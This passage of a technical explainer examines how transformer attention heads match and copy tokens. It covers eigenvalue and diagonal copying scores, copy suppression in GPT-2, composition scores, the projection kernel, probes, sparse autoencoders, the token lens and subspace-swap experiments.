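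For a version with softmax, Adler adds up the attention weights that the heads give each item and reports a link if the sum exceeds one half. The lower bound still holds, but the construction needs a total key dimension on the order of (m/d_model)(log m)², and contexts long enough that the stray attention from the other heads stays small at each item. The extra logarithm arises because dividing scores by √d_k leaves the correct item a lead of about √d_k/2, which has to exceed the logarithm of the context length. Larger query weights could widen the lead without adding dimensions, and it is unclear whether the extra factor is necessary. In experiments with softmax, the sharp rise came at a larger total key dimension, and several heads still did better than one whenever the embeddings were strongly compressed.

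The most realistic test used a full transformer block with GPT-2's token embeddings, which Adler kept fixed. Adler took the 6,144 most common tokens in a collection of Wikipedia articles and used a random permutation to assign each one a partner, which the block had to memorise. Each example contained 16 slots, each the sum of two token embeddings. Given a query token, the block had to find the slot containing that token's partner and output the other token in the slot. Adler varied the total key dimension from 64 to 512, split it among one to eight heads, and trained each configuration seven times.

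With two or more heads, accuracy rose steadily with the total dimension and began to level off near 512. Four or eight heads usually did best, although eight heads with only 8 dimensions each were too narrow. With one head and a total dimension of at least 256, some runs collapsed to near-zero accuracy and the rest stalled at about 81 percent.

This is good evidence that several heads help on this task, but interference between keys may not be the whole reason. For random embeddings, the narrow-head formula of Giorlandino and colleagues allows about 8,700 pairs in a single 64-dimensional head, more than the 6,144 here, although GPT-2's embeddings are not random. The collapsed runs also suggest a training problem. Besides matching, the block has to distinguish the answer from the memorised partner, because the chosen slot contains both. A second head could help by attending to the query token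 and lowering the partner's logit.

### When the match is blurred

Similar tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so a shared projection gives them similar codes. Suppose the code of " cat" has an overlap of 0.8 with that of " cats". If an exact match scores 7.4, the near match scores 5.9 and gets about a quarter as much attention. If the exact match scores 20, the near match gets only about 2 percent as much. A head can therefore be more or less tolerant of near matches with the same number of dimensions, depending on the magnitude of its queries and keys.

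Tolerance for inexact matches helps when a text repeats itself approximately. After " cats", what followed an earlier " cat" may still be a useful guess, and a word at the start of a sentence should match its lower-case form. In a list of passwords or a program with similar variable names, the same tolerance makes the head copy what followed the wrong token. The copying may be perfect, so the output alone does not show whether the error came from the match or from the value vector.

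Trained models seem to use partly separate heads for approximate and exact repetition. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry its meaning. They disabled the strongest heads of each type by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary text.

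In Llama-2-7B, disabling token induction heads destroyed the ability to copy random tokens but left translation largely intact. Disabling concept induction heads impaired translation and synonym production but not word-for-word copying. With 32 token induction heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form with the same meaning. Results for token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear. Models can therefore repeat meaning without exact wording, but Feucht and colleagues did not test whether short keys cause the difference. Concept heads also attend to different positions and write different information, which could explain it.

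The copied token needs a higher score than the match because it competes with the whole vocabulary, not just the other positions in the text. In GPT-2 with random codes, a match needs a score of about 7.4 to get half of the attention, and a copied token needs about 11.9 to get half of the probability. This difference shrinks in long texts, because every position competes for attention, even if its token is a repeat. With 128,000 positions, a match must score 11.8 above equally scored rivals to get half of the attention, about the same as a copied token needs in a vocabulary of that size.

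Measurements also suggest that matching a token is easier than producing the right output for it. In the GPT-2 head that suppresses copies, 95.72 percent of tokens were their own best match. On the output side, McDougall and colleagues used a looser standard, counting a token if it was among the ten whose logits fell most when the head attended to it, and 84.70 percent of tokens met it. In *Induction in Both Directions*, one representative induction head gave the attended token the largest logit for only about one in five source tokens. Neither study compared the two steps under the same standard. *Loki* (2024) found that keys and queries in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B varied mainly along relatively few directions, while values used nearly all of theirs. It attributes this difference to queries and keys only having to produce a single score, whereas values supply the content of the output.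 Values may also carry much more than token identity, so their higher dimension does not by itself show how many dimensions a copy needs.

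## How is copying measured from a head's weights?

The table of a head's direct effects on the logits, W_U W_O W_V W_E, depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can look for copying without running the model on any text. Each column shows how attending to one token changes the logits, and its diagonal entry is the change in that token's own logit. GPT-2's table is far too large to read entry by entry, so researchers need to summarise it.

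### Three summaries of the table

The simplest summary is the share of diagonal entries above zero. This test is lenient, because a token can raise its own logit while raising many others by more. Also, adding the same number to a whole column can change the sign of its diagonal entry without changing the probabilities after the softmax. Subtracting each column's average first fixes this.

A stricter summary ranks each diagonal entry within its own column. This applies the top-1 standard, or a looser top-k one, to every token in the vocabulary. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) does something similar with prompts. It passes the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer through a head's OV matrix and counts how often a chosen token is among the top five outputs. If the chosen token is the next item in a series, the same procedure finds heads that count upwards instead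 of copying.

The third summary uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue, λ. For the table, an eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. The usual score is

Σλ / Σ|λ|,

which is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number and −1 if every one is negative. Complex eigenvalues, which indicate rotation, come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls this score the fraction of positive eigenvalues, but it is not really a fraction, and one QK matrix in that paper scores −0.65.

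The eigenvalues are easy to compute because the table is a product of two narrow matrices. Write A for W_U W_O, which has 64 columns, and B for W_V W_E, which has 64 rows. If ABx = λx and λ is not zero, multiplying both sides by B gives

BA(Bx) = λ(Bx),

so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, a 64-by-64 matrix. Elhage and colleagues recommend this shortcut. It also shows how much the score leaves out, since at most 64 numbers summarise the behaviour of 50,257 tokens. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they determine how much an average token raises its own logit, but they can't identify the tokens that fail to do so.

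### Where the summaries disagree

Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Take a head with two tokens and this table:

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | −1.5 | 4 |

The diagonal sum is 3 and the determinant is (−1)(4) − (4)(−1.5) = 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and the score is 1, the maximum. But attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit. With only two tokens, token 1 still becomes more likely, because token 2's logit falls further. Adding a third token whose row and column are all zeros leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged. If all three logits start equal, attending to token 1 then lowers its probability from 33 to 23 percent.

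This can happen because the eigenvectors, (2, 1) and (4, 3), are only about 10 degrees apart. The vector for token 1 alone is the difference between two longer vectors, one along each eigenvector, and the matrix stretches one of them twice as much as the other. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would rule out a negative diagonal entry.

The toy head with eight tokens on a circle shows other ways for the summaries to disagree:

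| Head | Diagonal entries above zero | Tokens ranked first in their own column | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy head | all | all | 1 |
| Toy head with its output turned by 30 degrees | all | none | 0.87 |
| Toy head with its output reversed | none | none | −1 |
| Head that distinguishes only plural from singular words | all | none, because of ties | 1 |

The last head passes on a single number. Each plural word raises the logits of all plural words equally, so the diagonal and eigenvalue tests give perfect results even though the head can't copy any particular word.

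*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) suggests that negative self-effects are hard to avoid completely. With tied embeddings, a token's diagonal entry is e · (We), where e is its embedding and W is the OV matrix. This entry depends only on the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2. O'Desky proved that if the head dimension is at most half the model width, the symmetric part of almost any QK matrix has d_head positive and d_head negative eigenvalues. All 9,512 heads O'Desky checked, from fourteen models, fit this pattern.

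The theorem is about QK matrices, but the same algebra applies to an OV matrix because it is also a product of two narrow matrices. Almost every head therefore has some input directions that it writes back with a negative sign, even if all the nonzero eigenvalues of W itself are positive. A head that writes to exactly the directions it reads from can be an exception. The theorem doesn't determine how large the negative eigenvalues are, or whether any token's embedding lies in a direction where they dominate.

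### What a high eigenvalue score means

Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalue score to count 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, but they had reservations about it. They found it hard to decide which definition of copying was right, and they described positive eigenvalues as a sign of "copying on average" rather than proof. They kept the score because it agreed with their inspection of the tables and with the diagonal and rank tests.

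A high score is very unlikely to arise by chance. In a 64-by-64 matrix of independent random numbers, positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel, and the score is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A score near 1 is therefore strong evidence that training has made the head copy something, but much weaker evidence that it can copy a particular token, as the plural head shows. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, expect an induction head to have a high matching score but only a positive copying score, on a scale from −1 to 1. About half of random heads would have a positive copying score.

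The score also gives most weight to the largest eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models, embeddings and unembeddings vary mostly within a small fraction of the dimensions. A few broad distinctions between tokens could therefore dominate the score, while the finer differences between names contribute little.

*ReDeEP* (2024), which detects hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, uses the sum of the diagonal instead of the eigenvalues, on the grounds that finding the eigenvalues of such a large table takes too much computation. The 64-by-64 shortcut removes that obstacle. The diagonal sum has the same sign as the full score, but it doesn't show how much positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. *ReDeEP* calibrates its estimate with Gershgorin's theorem, which places every eigenvalue in a disc centred on a diagonal entry, whose radius is the sum of the absolute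 values of the other entries in that row. For random codes of 64 numbers and GPT-2's vocabulary, the centres would be at 1 and the radii about 5,000, so the theorem would barely narrow the range of possible eigenvalues.

### What the head actually reads

Researchers compute the table as if a head read raw embeddings, but layer normalization first divides each vector by a measure of its size. This division is the only part of layer normalization that they can't merge into the weights. They can apply it to every embedding in advance for a first-layer head, but for later heads the divisor depends on the rest of the text. Dividing a column by a positive number doesn't change the signs or ranking of its entries, so it doesn't affect the diagonal and rank tests. The eigenvalue score can change because it combines columns that may need different divisors.

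A later head also reads what earlier layers have added. In GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward layer matters so much that McDougall and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with that layer's output, which they call the effective embedding. They compute it with attention switched off, so it depends only on the token. To test this, they ran GPT-2 on 3,000 documents and subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream right after the first feed-forward layer. The average prediction error fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers seem to make little use of the original embedding.

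The corrected table is W_U W_O W_V E′, where the columns of E′ are the effective embeddings. The eigenvalue shortcut still works because the head's value vectors have only 64 numbers. The correction is especially important with tied embeddings, since the original table would compare each output vector with an identical input vector that later heads hardly use.

The effective embedding is still an approximation. McDougall and colleagues tested it on the keys of head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), using examples where the head was especially useful. When they kept only the part of the key input along the effective embedding, attention to the relevant tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was 0.06 when they instead used a fuller input, taken from a run in which earlier heads could attend only to the current token and the start of the text. Some of what the head uses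 therefore comes from later layers or from other tokens.

### A head that copies with a minus sign

L10H7 lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so it needs the same information about the token's identity as a copying head. Reversing the sign of its output matrix would turn every reduction into an equal increase and leave the rank of the table at 64. If the table's most negative entries are the ones that pair each token with itself, the head's 64 numbers must carry enough information to identify the token.

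McDougall and colleagues computed the corrected table for the whole vocabulary. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, and for 98.86 percent it was in the lowest 5 percent. A random entry would be among the ten most negative 0.02 percent of the time, so the head distinguishes most tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their", whose unembedding vectors tend to be shorter than average in GPT-2.

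The top-10 standard is easier to meet than top-1. Narrowing 50,257 tokens to one takes 15.6 bits, narrowing them to ten takes 12.3, and narrowing them to the lowest 5 percent takes 4.3. The estimated number of dimensions needed with random codes falls from 2 ln V (about 22) for top-1 to 2 ln(V/10) (about 17) for top-10. The top-10 standard also allows some confusion between similar tokens.

McDougall and colleagues looked at cases in real text where the head L10H7 gave a token at least 10 percent of its attention. In 78.24 percent of them, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also report that in 42 percent of cases the token was in the top ten but not first. If both figures describe the same cases, the attended token came first in only about 36 percent of them.

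When a token was in the top ten but not first, the token that came first was closely related to it in 90 percent of cases, such as a plural, a capitalised form or a word with the same root. These pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.52, and McDougall and colleagues doubt that vector similarity explains the whole effect. Suppressing related words may be part of the head's function, in which case the top-1 test would count useful behaviour as error.

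"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" measures how much of L10H7's effect on predictions comes from suppressing attended tokens by removing everything else from the head's output. For each source token, this ablation keeps only the part of the output that lies along that token's unembedding vector, and only if that part is negative. This preserved 81.1 percent of the head's direct effect, measured by the change in the model's probabilities. When the head was also limited to source tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, 76.9 percent remained.

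These percentages depend on the measure. Measured by the absolute change in prediction error, the combined restriction preserved only 45 percent of the effect. Each restriction alone also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a high percentage is not specific to copy suppression. The table is better evidence than the restricted runs that L10H7 identifies individual tokens. The restricted runs mainly show that the head uses this ability on ordinary text.

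### How many directions does a head use?

A head could have 64 dimensions available and rely on only a few. Singular value decomposition (SVD) measures this by splitting the OV matrix into simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

Each part reads how far the input extends along a direction v, multiplies that number by a strength s, and writes the result along a direction u. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. The strengths, called singular values, are never negative. The head mostly passes on a single number if one strength is much larger than the rest, and it uses all 64 of its dimensions equally if the strengths are all equal.

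A head's singular values do not show whether it copies, because flipping the sign of the head's output, or rotating it, leaves them unchanged. Whether a singular component contributes to copying depends on how its reading and writing directions line up with the embeddings and unembeddings. A component with a large singular value may also carry little information if tokens hardly differ along its reading direction.

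Trained heads seem to use most of their dimensions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, estimated the ranks of GPT-2 small's weight matrices from their singular values and found reasonably good support for treating them as full rank. For QK matrices, *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) reports that strength is spread fairly evenly across directions in all five models it examined. In the three models with 128 dimensions per head, the median head needed 66 to 75 directions to account for 90 percent of the total squared strength. On actual text, the same heads' attention needed only 10 or 11, so a typical text uses far fewer directions than the weights provide.

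Some of a head's directions may serve purposes other than identifying tokens. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, studied L9H6 in GPT-2 small, which helps to supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence where one of two people, such as John and Mary, gives something to the other. Different singular directions turned out to have different functions:

| Direction, in order of strength | What it responds to |
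|---|---|
| 1st | the first token of the text, 20 to 25 times as strongly as later tokens |
| 7th | names (average +3.5) as opposed to actions such as "went" (average −4.4) |
| 28th | names, often more strongly at their first mention |

The first direction mostly encodes position and carries little information about which token is there. The seventh helps identify tokens, because whether a word is a name is part of its identity, but it can't be used to tell "John" from "Mary". A head can therefore use 64 dimensions but have fewer than 64 that help tell similar tokens apart.

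Ahmad and colleagues also trained a mask that switched off as many directions as possible throughout the model while preserving its predictions. With about 9 percent of the directions left, accuracy on sentences of this kind was 70 percent, compared with 79 percent for the full model. This task only requires choosing between two names, so 9 percent may not be enough to copy an arbitrary token.

Singular directions don't necessarily correspond to separate functions. When several singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their directions into mixtures of one another. Labels for what each direction does are therefore less reliable for heads whose strength is spread evenly across directions. Researchers can also look for directions in a head's activations instead of its weights, for example with sparse autoencoders.

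### Do two heads use the same directions?

An induction head can only match tokens if its key matrix reads the directions that the previous-token head writes to. Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score to measure this:

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the later head's QK matrix, and ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Similar scores measure how much the earlier head affects the later head's queries and values.

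Query composition offers another way to build an induction head. Li and colleagues describe a version in which a first-layer head attends from the current token to its earlier occurrence and copies that occurrence's position. The second head then uses that position in its query to find the next token. The first head's value vector therefore has to carry a position instead of a token's identity.

In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found significant composition only between one previous-token head and the keys of the induction heads. They later discovered an error in the software that produced their composition diagram. To save time, the software had reordered the matrices before computing the norm. Changing AB to BA preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, which is why the 64-by-64 shortcut works, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and B has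 rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is zero and BA is not.

The incorrect calculation measured whether the induction head's queries used the same directions that the previous-token head wrote to. A working induction head should have this property, so the link between the two heads stood out unusually clearly. The corrected diagram still showed this link, but two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

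A high composition score shows that the later head reads what the earlier one writes, but not that it matches identical tokens. To test for matching, Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue test to the combined matrix that compares the current token with the token before each source position. All the induction heads scored strongly positive on both this test and the OV test. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) makes a similar distinction, using one score for the diagonal of the combined matrix and another for the smallest angle between the directions one head writes and those the other reads.

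Composition scores are harder to interpret in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of GPT-2 small heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became clearer when they used SVD to split each head into 64 parts and scored the parts separately. In L8H6, whose output reduces a later head's attention to one of the names in the text, one part scored five standard deviations above the average.

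Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier between a previous-token head, L4H11, and the keys of an induction head, L5H5. The two connections may differ because they carry different amounts of information. A signal to ignore one of two names can fit into a single number, but matching any token requires many dimensions, so no single part should dominate. The researchers did not test this explanation.

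### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few strong directions, so they propose comparing which directions two heads use, regardless of strength. Each weight matrix of a GPT-2 head defines a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The comparison pairs the two closest unit vectors, one from each subspace, then the two closest that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until there are 64 pairs. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles within these pairs.

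If two subspaces share some axes and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals the number of shared dimensions. For GPT-2's 64-dimensional subspaces, it ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces give about 64²/768 = 5.3. The composition score is less intuitive because, for two heads whose directions are all equally strong, it is about 0.04 for random subspaces and only 0.125 for identical ones.

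In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the output matrices of first-layer heads with the key matrices of second-layer heads. The kernel was large only between the two strongest previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these two pairs, and relatively high for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the kernel again linked previous-token heads, including L4H11 and L5H6, to induction heads. More of these pairs were among the kernel's 20 highest scores for keys than among the composition score's 20 highest.

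They also tested whether high-scoring pairs contained heads identified in earlier work on the two-name task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the kernel scored 0.451 for connections through keys, and the composition score reached 0.352. For connections through values, the kernel scored 0.289, and another similarity measure reached 0.428. A measure that finds real but undocumented connections could do poorly on this test, because results are judged against known heads. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the method is harder to apply when heads share keys and values, as they do in many newer models.

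The kernel measures how many dimensions two heads share, but not whether they use the same code in those dimensions. The induction head's query and key matrices could rotate the codes so that a token matched a different one. By the earlier estimate for random codes, a head needs about 22 dimensions to match any token against GPT-2's whole vocabulary, so the random overlap of 5.3 dimensions would be far too small.

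## How are token identities read from a head's activations?

Tables computed from weights give only an approximation of what a head reads in later layers. Researchers can avoid the approximation by running the model on real text, recording the head's vectors and looking for the token's identity in them.

### Training a probe to name the token

A linear probe is a simple classifier of vectors from inside a model. For a GPT-2 head, one could record value vectors at many positions, label each with the token at its position, and train a matrix of 50,257 rows and 64 columns to give that token the highest score. The probe scores tokens by dot products, as the model does, but training can fit the probe's 3.2 million weights to the head, while the head's direct path to the logits has to use the scoring vectors in W_U W_O. A probe can also be trained on the head's output, with the most attended token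 as the label, but its accuracy then also depends on how sharply the head attends.

High accuracy would show that a linear readout can identify the token from 64 numbers. This is easy in the first layer, because a token has nearly the same value vector wherever it appears. Even a random value matrix would give almost every token a distinguishable code, since random codes need only about 22 dimensions, so a fair test would compare the trained head with a random one. The probe is more informative in later layers, where the value vector also contains information about the surrounding text. By the earlier estimate for averages of several tokens, a typical GPT-2 token should remain identifiable until the part of the vector that comes from the surrounding text has about twice the squared length of the token's own code.

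Even a probe with perfect accuracy would not show that the model uses the token identities. A head computes a value vector at every position, including positions it never attends to, so a probe can identify tokens from vectors that have no effect on the output. The model may also use the code differently from the probe. If the sign of the toy head's output is flipped, a probe can still identify all eight tokens, but each token then lowers its own logit.

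### One feature per token

A probe finds only the information that its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each recorded vector from a few of them. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to attention layers. At each position, they joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer, taken before the output matrix, into one vector z. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 numbers. The autoencoder approximates it as

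z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction and each f is a strength of zero or more. The network computes the strengths from z, and a ReLU sets most of them to zero. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few directions at a time. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

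Suppose a layer contains a head that copies every token, and the tokens' codes are unrelated to one another. The head's part of z is then close to one of 50,257 different vectors. To rebuild each vector from a single direction, the autoencoder would need a feature for each token, or about 50,000 for this head alone. It would need far fewer if the codes had shared parts, such as a stem and an ending. In the extreme case, where any two parts can combine to form a code, 318 features would be enough, because they form 50,403 pairs. Training also does little to make an autoencoder learn a feature for a token that the head almost never copies.

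Kissane and colleagues found features for single tokens. One feature in a two-layer model is active when induction would predict "board" as the next token, as at the second "black" in a text that has already contained "blackboard". They report hundreds of similar features for other tokens. Strong activations of the "board" feature were highly specific to this pattern, while weak ones also occurred elsewhere. Overlap between token codes is one possible cause of the weak activations. In a million tokens of text, the feature missed 68 cases that fitted the pattern, and a manual check suggested that "board" was a poor prediction in all of them.

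They trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76 to 99 percent of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, compared with setting the output to zero. The researchers sampled only 30 active features per layer and could interpret about 80 percent of them.

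The features also suggest that few heads devote all their dimensions to one task. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely associated with it. All ten were closely related to one another in only 14 heads. One head in layer 10, for example, can't reserve all 64 of its dimensions for token identity, because it both copies digits and helps to complete web addresses. Removing it did more damage on each task than removing any other head in that layer.

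### Larger autoencoders

Later work made the lists of features much longer. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with a million features on Llama 3.1 8B, or about eight features for each token in the model's vocabulary. With standard training, 87 percent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens of text. By this definition, a working feature for copying a very rare token could count as dead.

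Wang and colleagues attribute dead features to the shape of the data. Attention outputs vary mainly along some of the available directions, so many features that start in random directions match the data poorly. They measured this with the effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions if the data varies equally in all of them and is smaller if a few dominate. It was about 60 percent of the width for attention outputs and about 90 percent for the residual stream. Starting the features within the directions along which the data mainly varies and using a different optimiser reduced the share of dead features to below 1 percent.

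*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers another explanation. If a layer's activations have a large average offset, features that point away from it start out dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, a measure of these outliers predicted how many features would be dead at the start of training, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89. Both causes could contribute. A missing token feature may therefore reflect a problem in training the autoencoder, and does not prove that the head fails to distinguish the token.

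*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction and are active only occasionally. Some of them behave like cleaner, more specialised induction heads. A head with one output direction always promotes the same tokens, so covering a whole vocabulary would take tens of thousands of such heads, unless several combine to represent each token.

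### The token lens

Heads that copy tokens must extract token identity from the residual stream, so their weights can serve as a filter for it. In November 2025, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned this idea into a tool they call the token lens. They took the 80 heads in Llama 2 7B that most increased the probability of the correct token when the model copied random text, and added up their OV matrices:

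L = sum over the 80 heads of W_O W_V.

Multiplying a hidden state (a residual stream vector) by L gives roughly what these heads would write if they all attended to that position. The approximation assumes that layers represent tokens similarly, since it applies heads from many layers to a hidden state from one. A second lens uses the 80 strongest concept induction heads, which carry the meanings of words.

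The tests used word analogies. For example, the researchers took the hidden states for "coding", "code" and "dance", applied a lens to each, and calculated coding − code + dance. The answer counted as correct if, among the words in the task, "dancing" had the nearest vector. They compared the two lenses with untransformed hidden states and with a lens that summed the OV matrices of all the model's heads.

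The main figure they report is the concept lens's 80 percent accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, compared with 47 percent for untransformed hidden states. They show the token lens's accuracies only in plots. It did best on tasks that change a word's spelling, such as forming participles, and only the token lens worked for verb endings, as in "search" and "searches". The lens built from all heads was at least as good on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Wrong answers were often words from the question.

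These results are good evidence that token-copying heads read information about a word's written form, but weak evidence about capacity, because each answer only had to be closer than the other words in the task, not the whole vocabulary. The lens also combines 80 heads of 128 dimensions each, so it does not show what a single head can carry.

### Splitting the residual stream into subspaces

The token lens starts from heads that researchers have already identified. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for structure in the residual stream without choosing any heads or labels. Facts that exclude one another, such as two different previous tokens, can share a few dimensions through superposition. Facts of different kinds, such as the previous token and the topic, occur together, so they should occupy perpendicular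 subspaces.

Neighbour distance minimisation rotates the residual stream and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It then adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance between each recorded vector and its nearest neighbour within each block. If a block holds only the previous token, all positions that follow "the" should be close together in it. Distances are larger if the block also holds part of the topic, because a close neighbour has to match on both. The method starts with small blocks of equal size and merges those that share too much information. In a test with two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features in 12 dimensions, it recovered one six-dimensional subspace for each group.

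Huang and Hahn then applied the method to GPT-2 small's residual stream. To interpret each subspace, they looked at which texts produced similar vectors in it.

| Content of the subspaces | Dimensions after layer 4 | Dimensions after layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local context, including the current token | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 | 128, 96, 96, 64, 32 |
| Previous token | 64 | none found |
| Repetition of the current token | 64 | none found |
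| Induction output | none found | 64 |
| Topic | 32 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 32 | 32 |
| Grammatical role | none found | 64 |
| Unclear | 32, 32 | 32, 32, 32, 32 |

The previous-token subspace holds what the previous-token heads have written, and the induction-output subspace holds the token that the induction heads have copied. Both have 64 dimensions, the same as a single head, but this match is partly a product of the method, which starts with 32-dimensional blocks, so every subspace size is a multiple of 32. The sizes are consistent with the estimate of about 22 dimensions for random codes, but they can't confirm it, because the method could not have found a subspace that small.

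### Does the model use what these methods find?

The most direct test is to swap value vectors. When a text contains " Ralph", researchers can replace the head's value vector at that position with one recorded for " Mary", leaving the attention weights unchanged. If the model becomes more likely to write " Mary", the value vector carried the token's identity and the model used it. Removing every direction that a full-vocabulary probe uses would be less informative, because the probe's 50,257 scoring vectors would normally span all 64 dimensions and removing them would erase the head's entire output.

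*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used activation swaps to study how a model assembles a word from several tokens. Three heads in one early layer together accounted for 39 percent of the measured effect. Nearly all of the layer's effect came from the value vectors at one position, and swapping queries, keys or attention patterns changed little. The three heads' outputs had an average cosine of 0.053 with the embedding direction they helped build, so similarity alone would have been an unreliable measure of their importance.

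Huang and Hahn swapped the contents of one subspace at a time. In the two-name task, which used sentences in which John gives Mary a drink, they replaced one subspace of the vectors just after the two names with its contents from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. Replacing the previous-token subspace reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 3.60 logits. No other subspace had an effect above 0.03, although some of those labelled local context also encode recent tokens. They tested the induction-output subspace with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Replacing the stored "32" with "01" in this subspace reduced the total probability of valid endings by about 30 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other subspace.

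Some kinds of information were less concentrated. Huang and Hahn scored concentration from 0, for effects spread evenly over all subspaces, to nearly 1, for effects in just one. Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from groups of autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. The 0.71 is probably a little high, because they chose the settings that scored best on these same tests. When they swapped the repeated name's identity in a later layer, the score was only 0.50 before adjusting for the sizes of the subspaces.

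They also tested two larger models on texts that contradict a known fact, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, one 64-dimensional subspace mainly affected the model's ability to repeat the answer from the text. A different 256-dimensional subspace affected its ability to recall the true answer. The smaller subspace might carry the copied word or the signal that the name has appeared before, and the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

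A swap can also create an effect that the model does not normally produce. Suppose one coordinate, x, encodes the token but does not affect the output, while a second coordinate, y, affects the output but is always zero. Token A gives the vector (1, 0) and token B gives (−1, 0). If researchers swap only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the vector for A becomes (0, −1). The output changes because y is no longer zero, so the diagonal seems to carry the token's identity even though the model never uses it to do so. Huang and Hahn argue that their method is unlikely to choose this diagonal, because the two diagonal directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), would share a lot of information and the method keeps shared information low.

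Removing features has given the clearest results for single tokens. When the "board" feature was removed, 82 percent of the total increase in prediction error came from places where "board" was the correct next token. On the sentences about John and Mary, Kissane and colleagues removed features from layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered, all of which respond to a repeated name according to whether its first mention came before or after "and". They then confirmed this without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra words but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 percent of the correct name's lead, measured against setting the outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43 percent remained. The model therefore made little use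 of the name's identity in these outputs, even if a probe could have read it there.

Disabling the heads behind the token lens also destroys the model's ability to copy random tokens. The test had to use random tokens because, as Feucht and colleagues found, the same model could still copy lists of English words using its concept heads. When they moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model wrote the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. These interventions replaced the outputs of whole heads, so they do not show which directions within a head matter.

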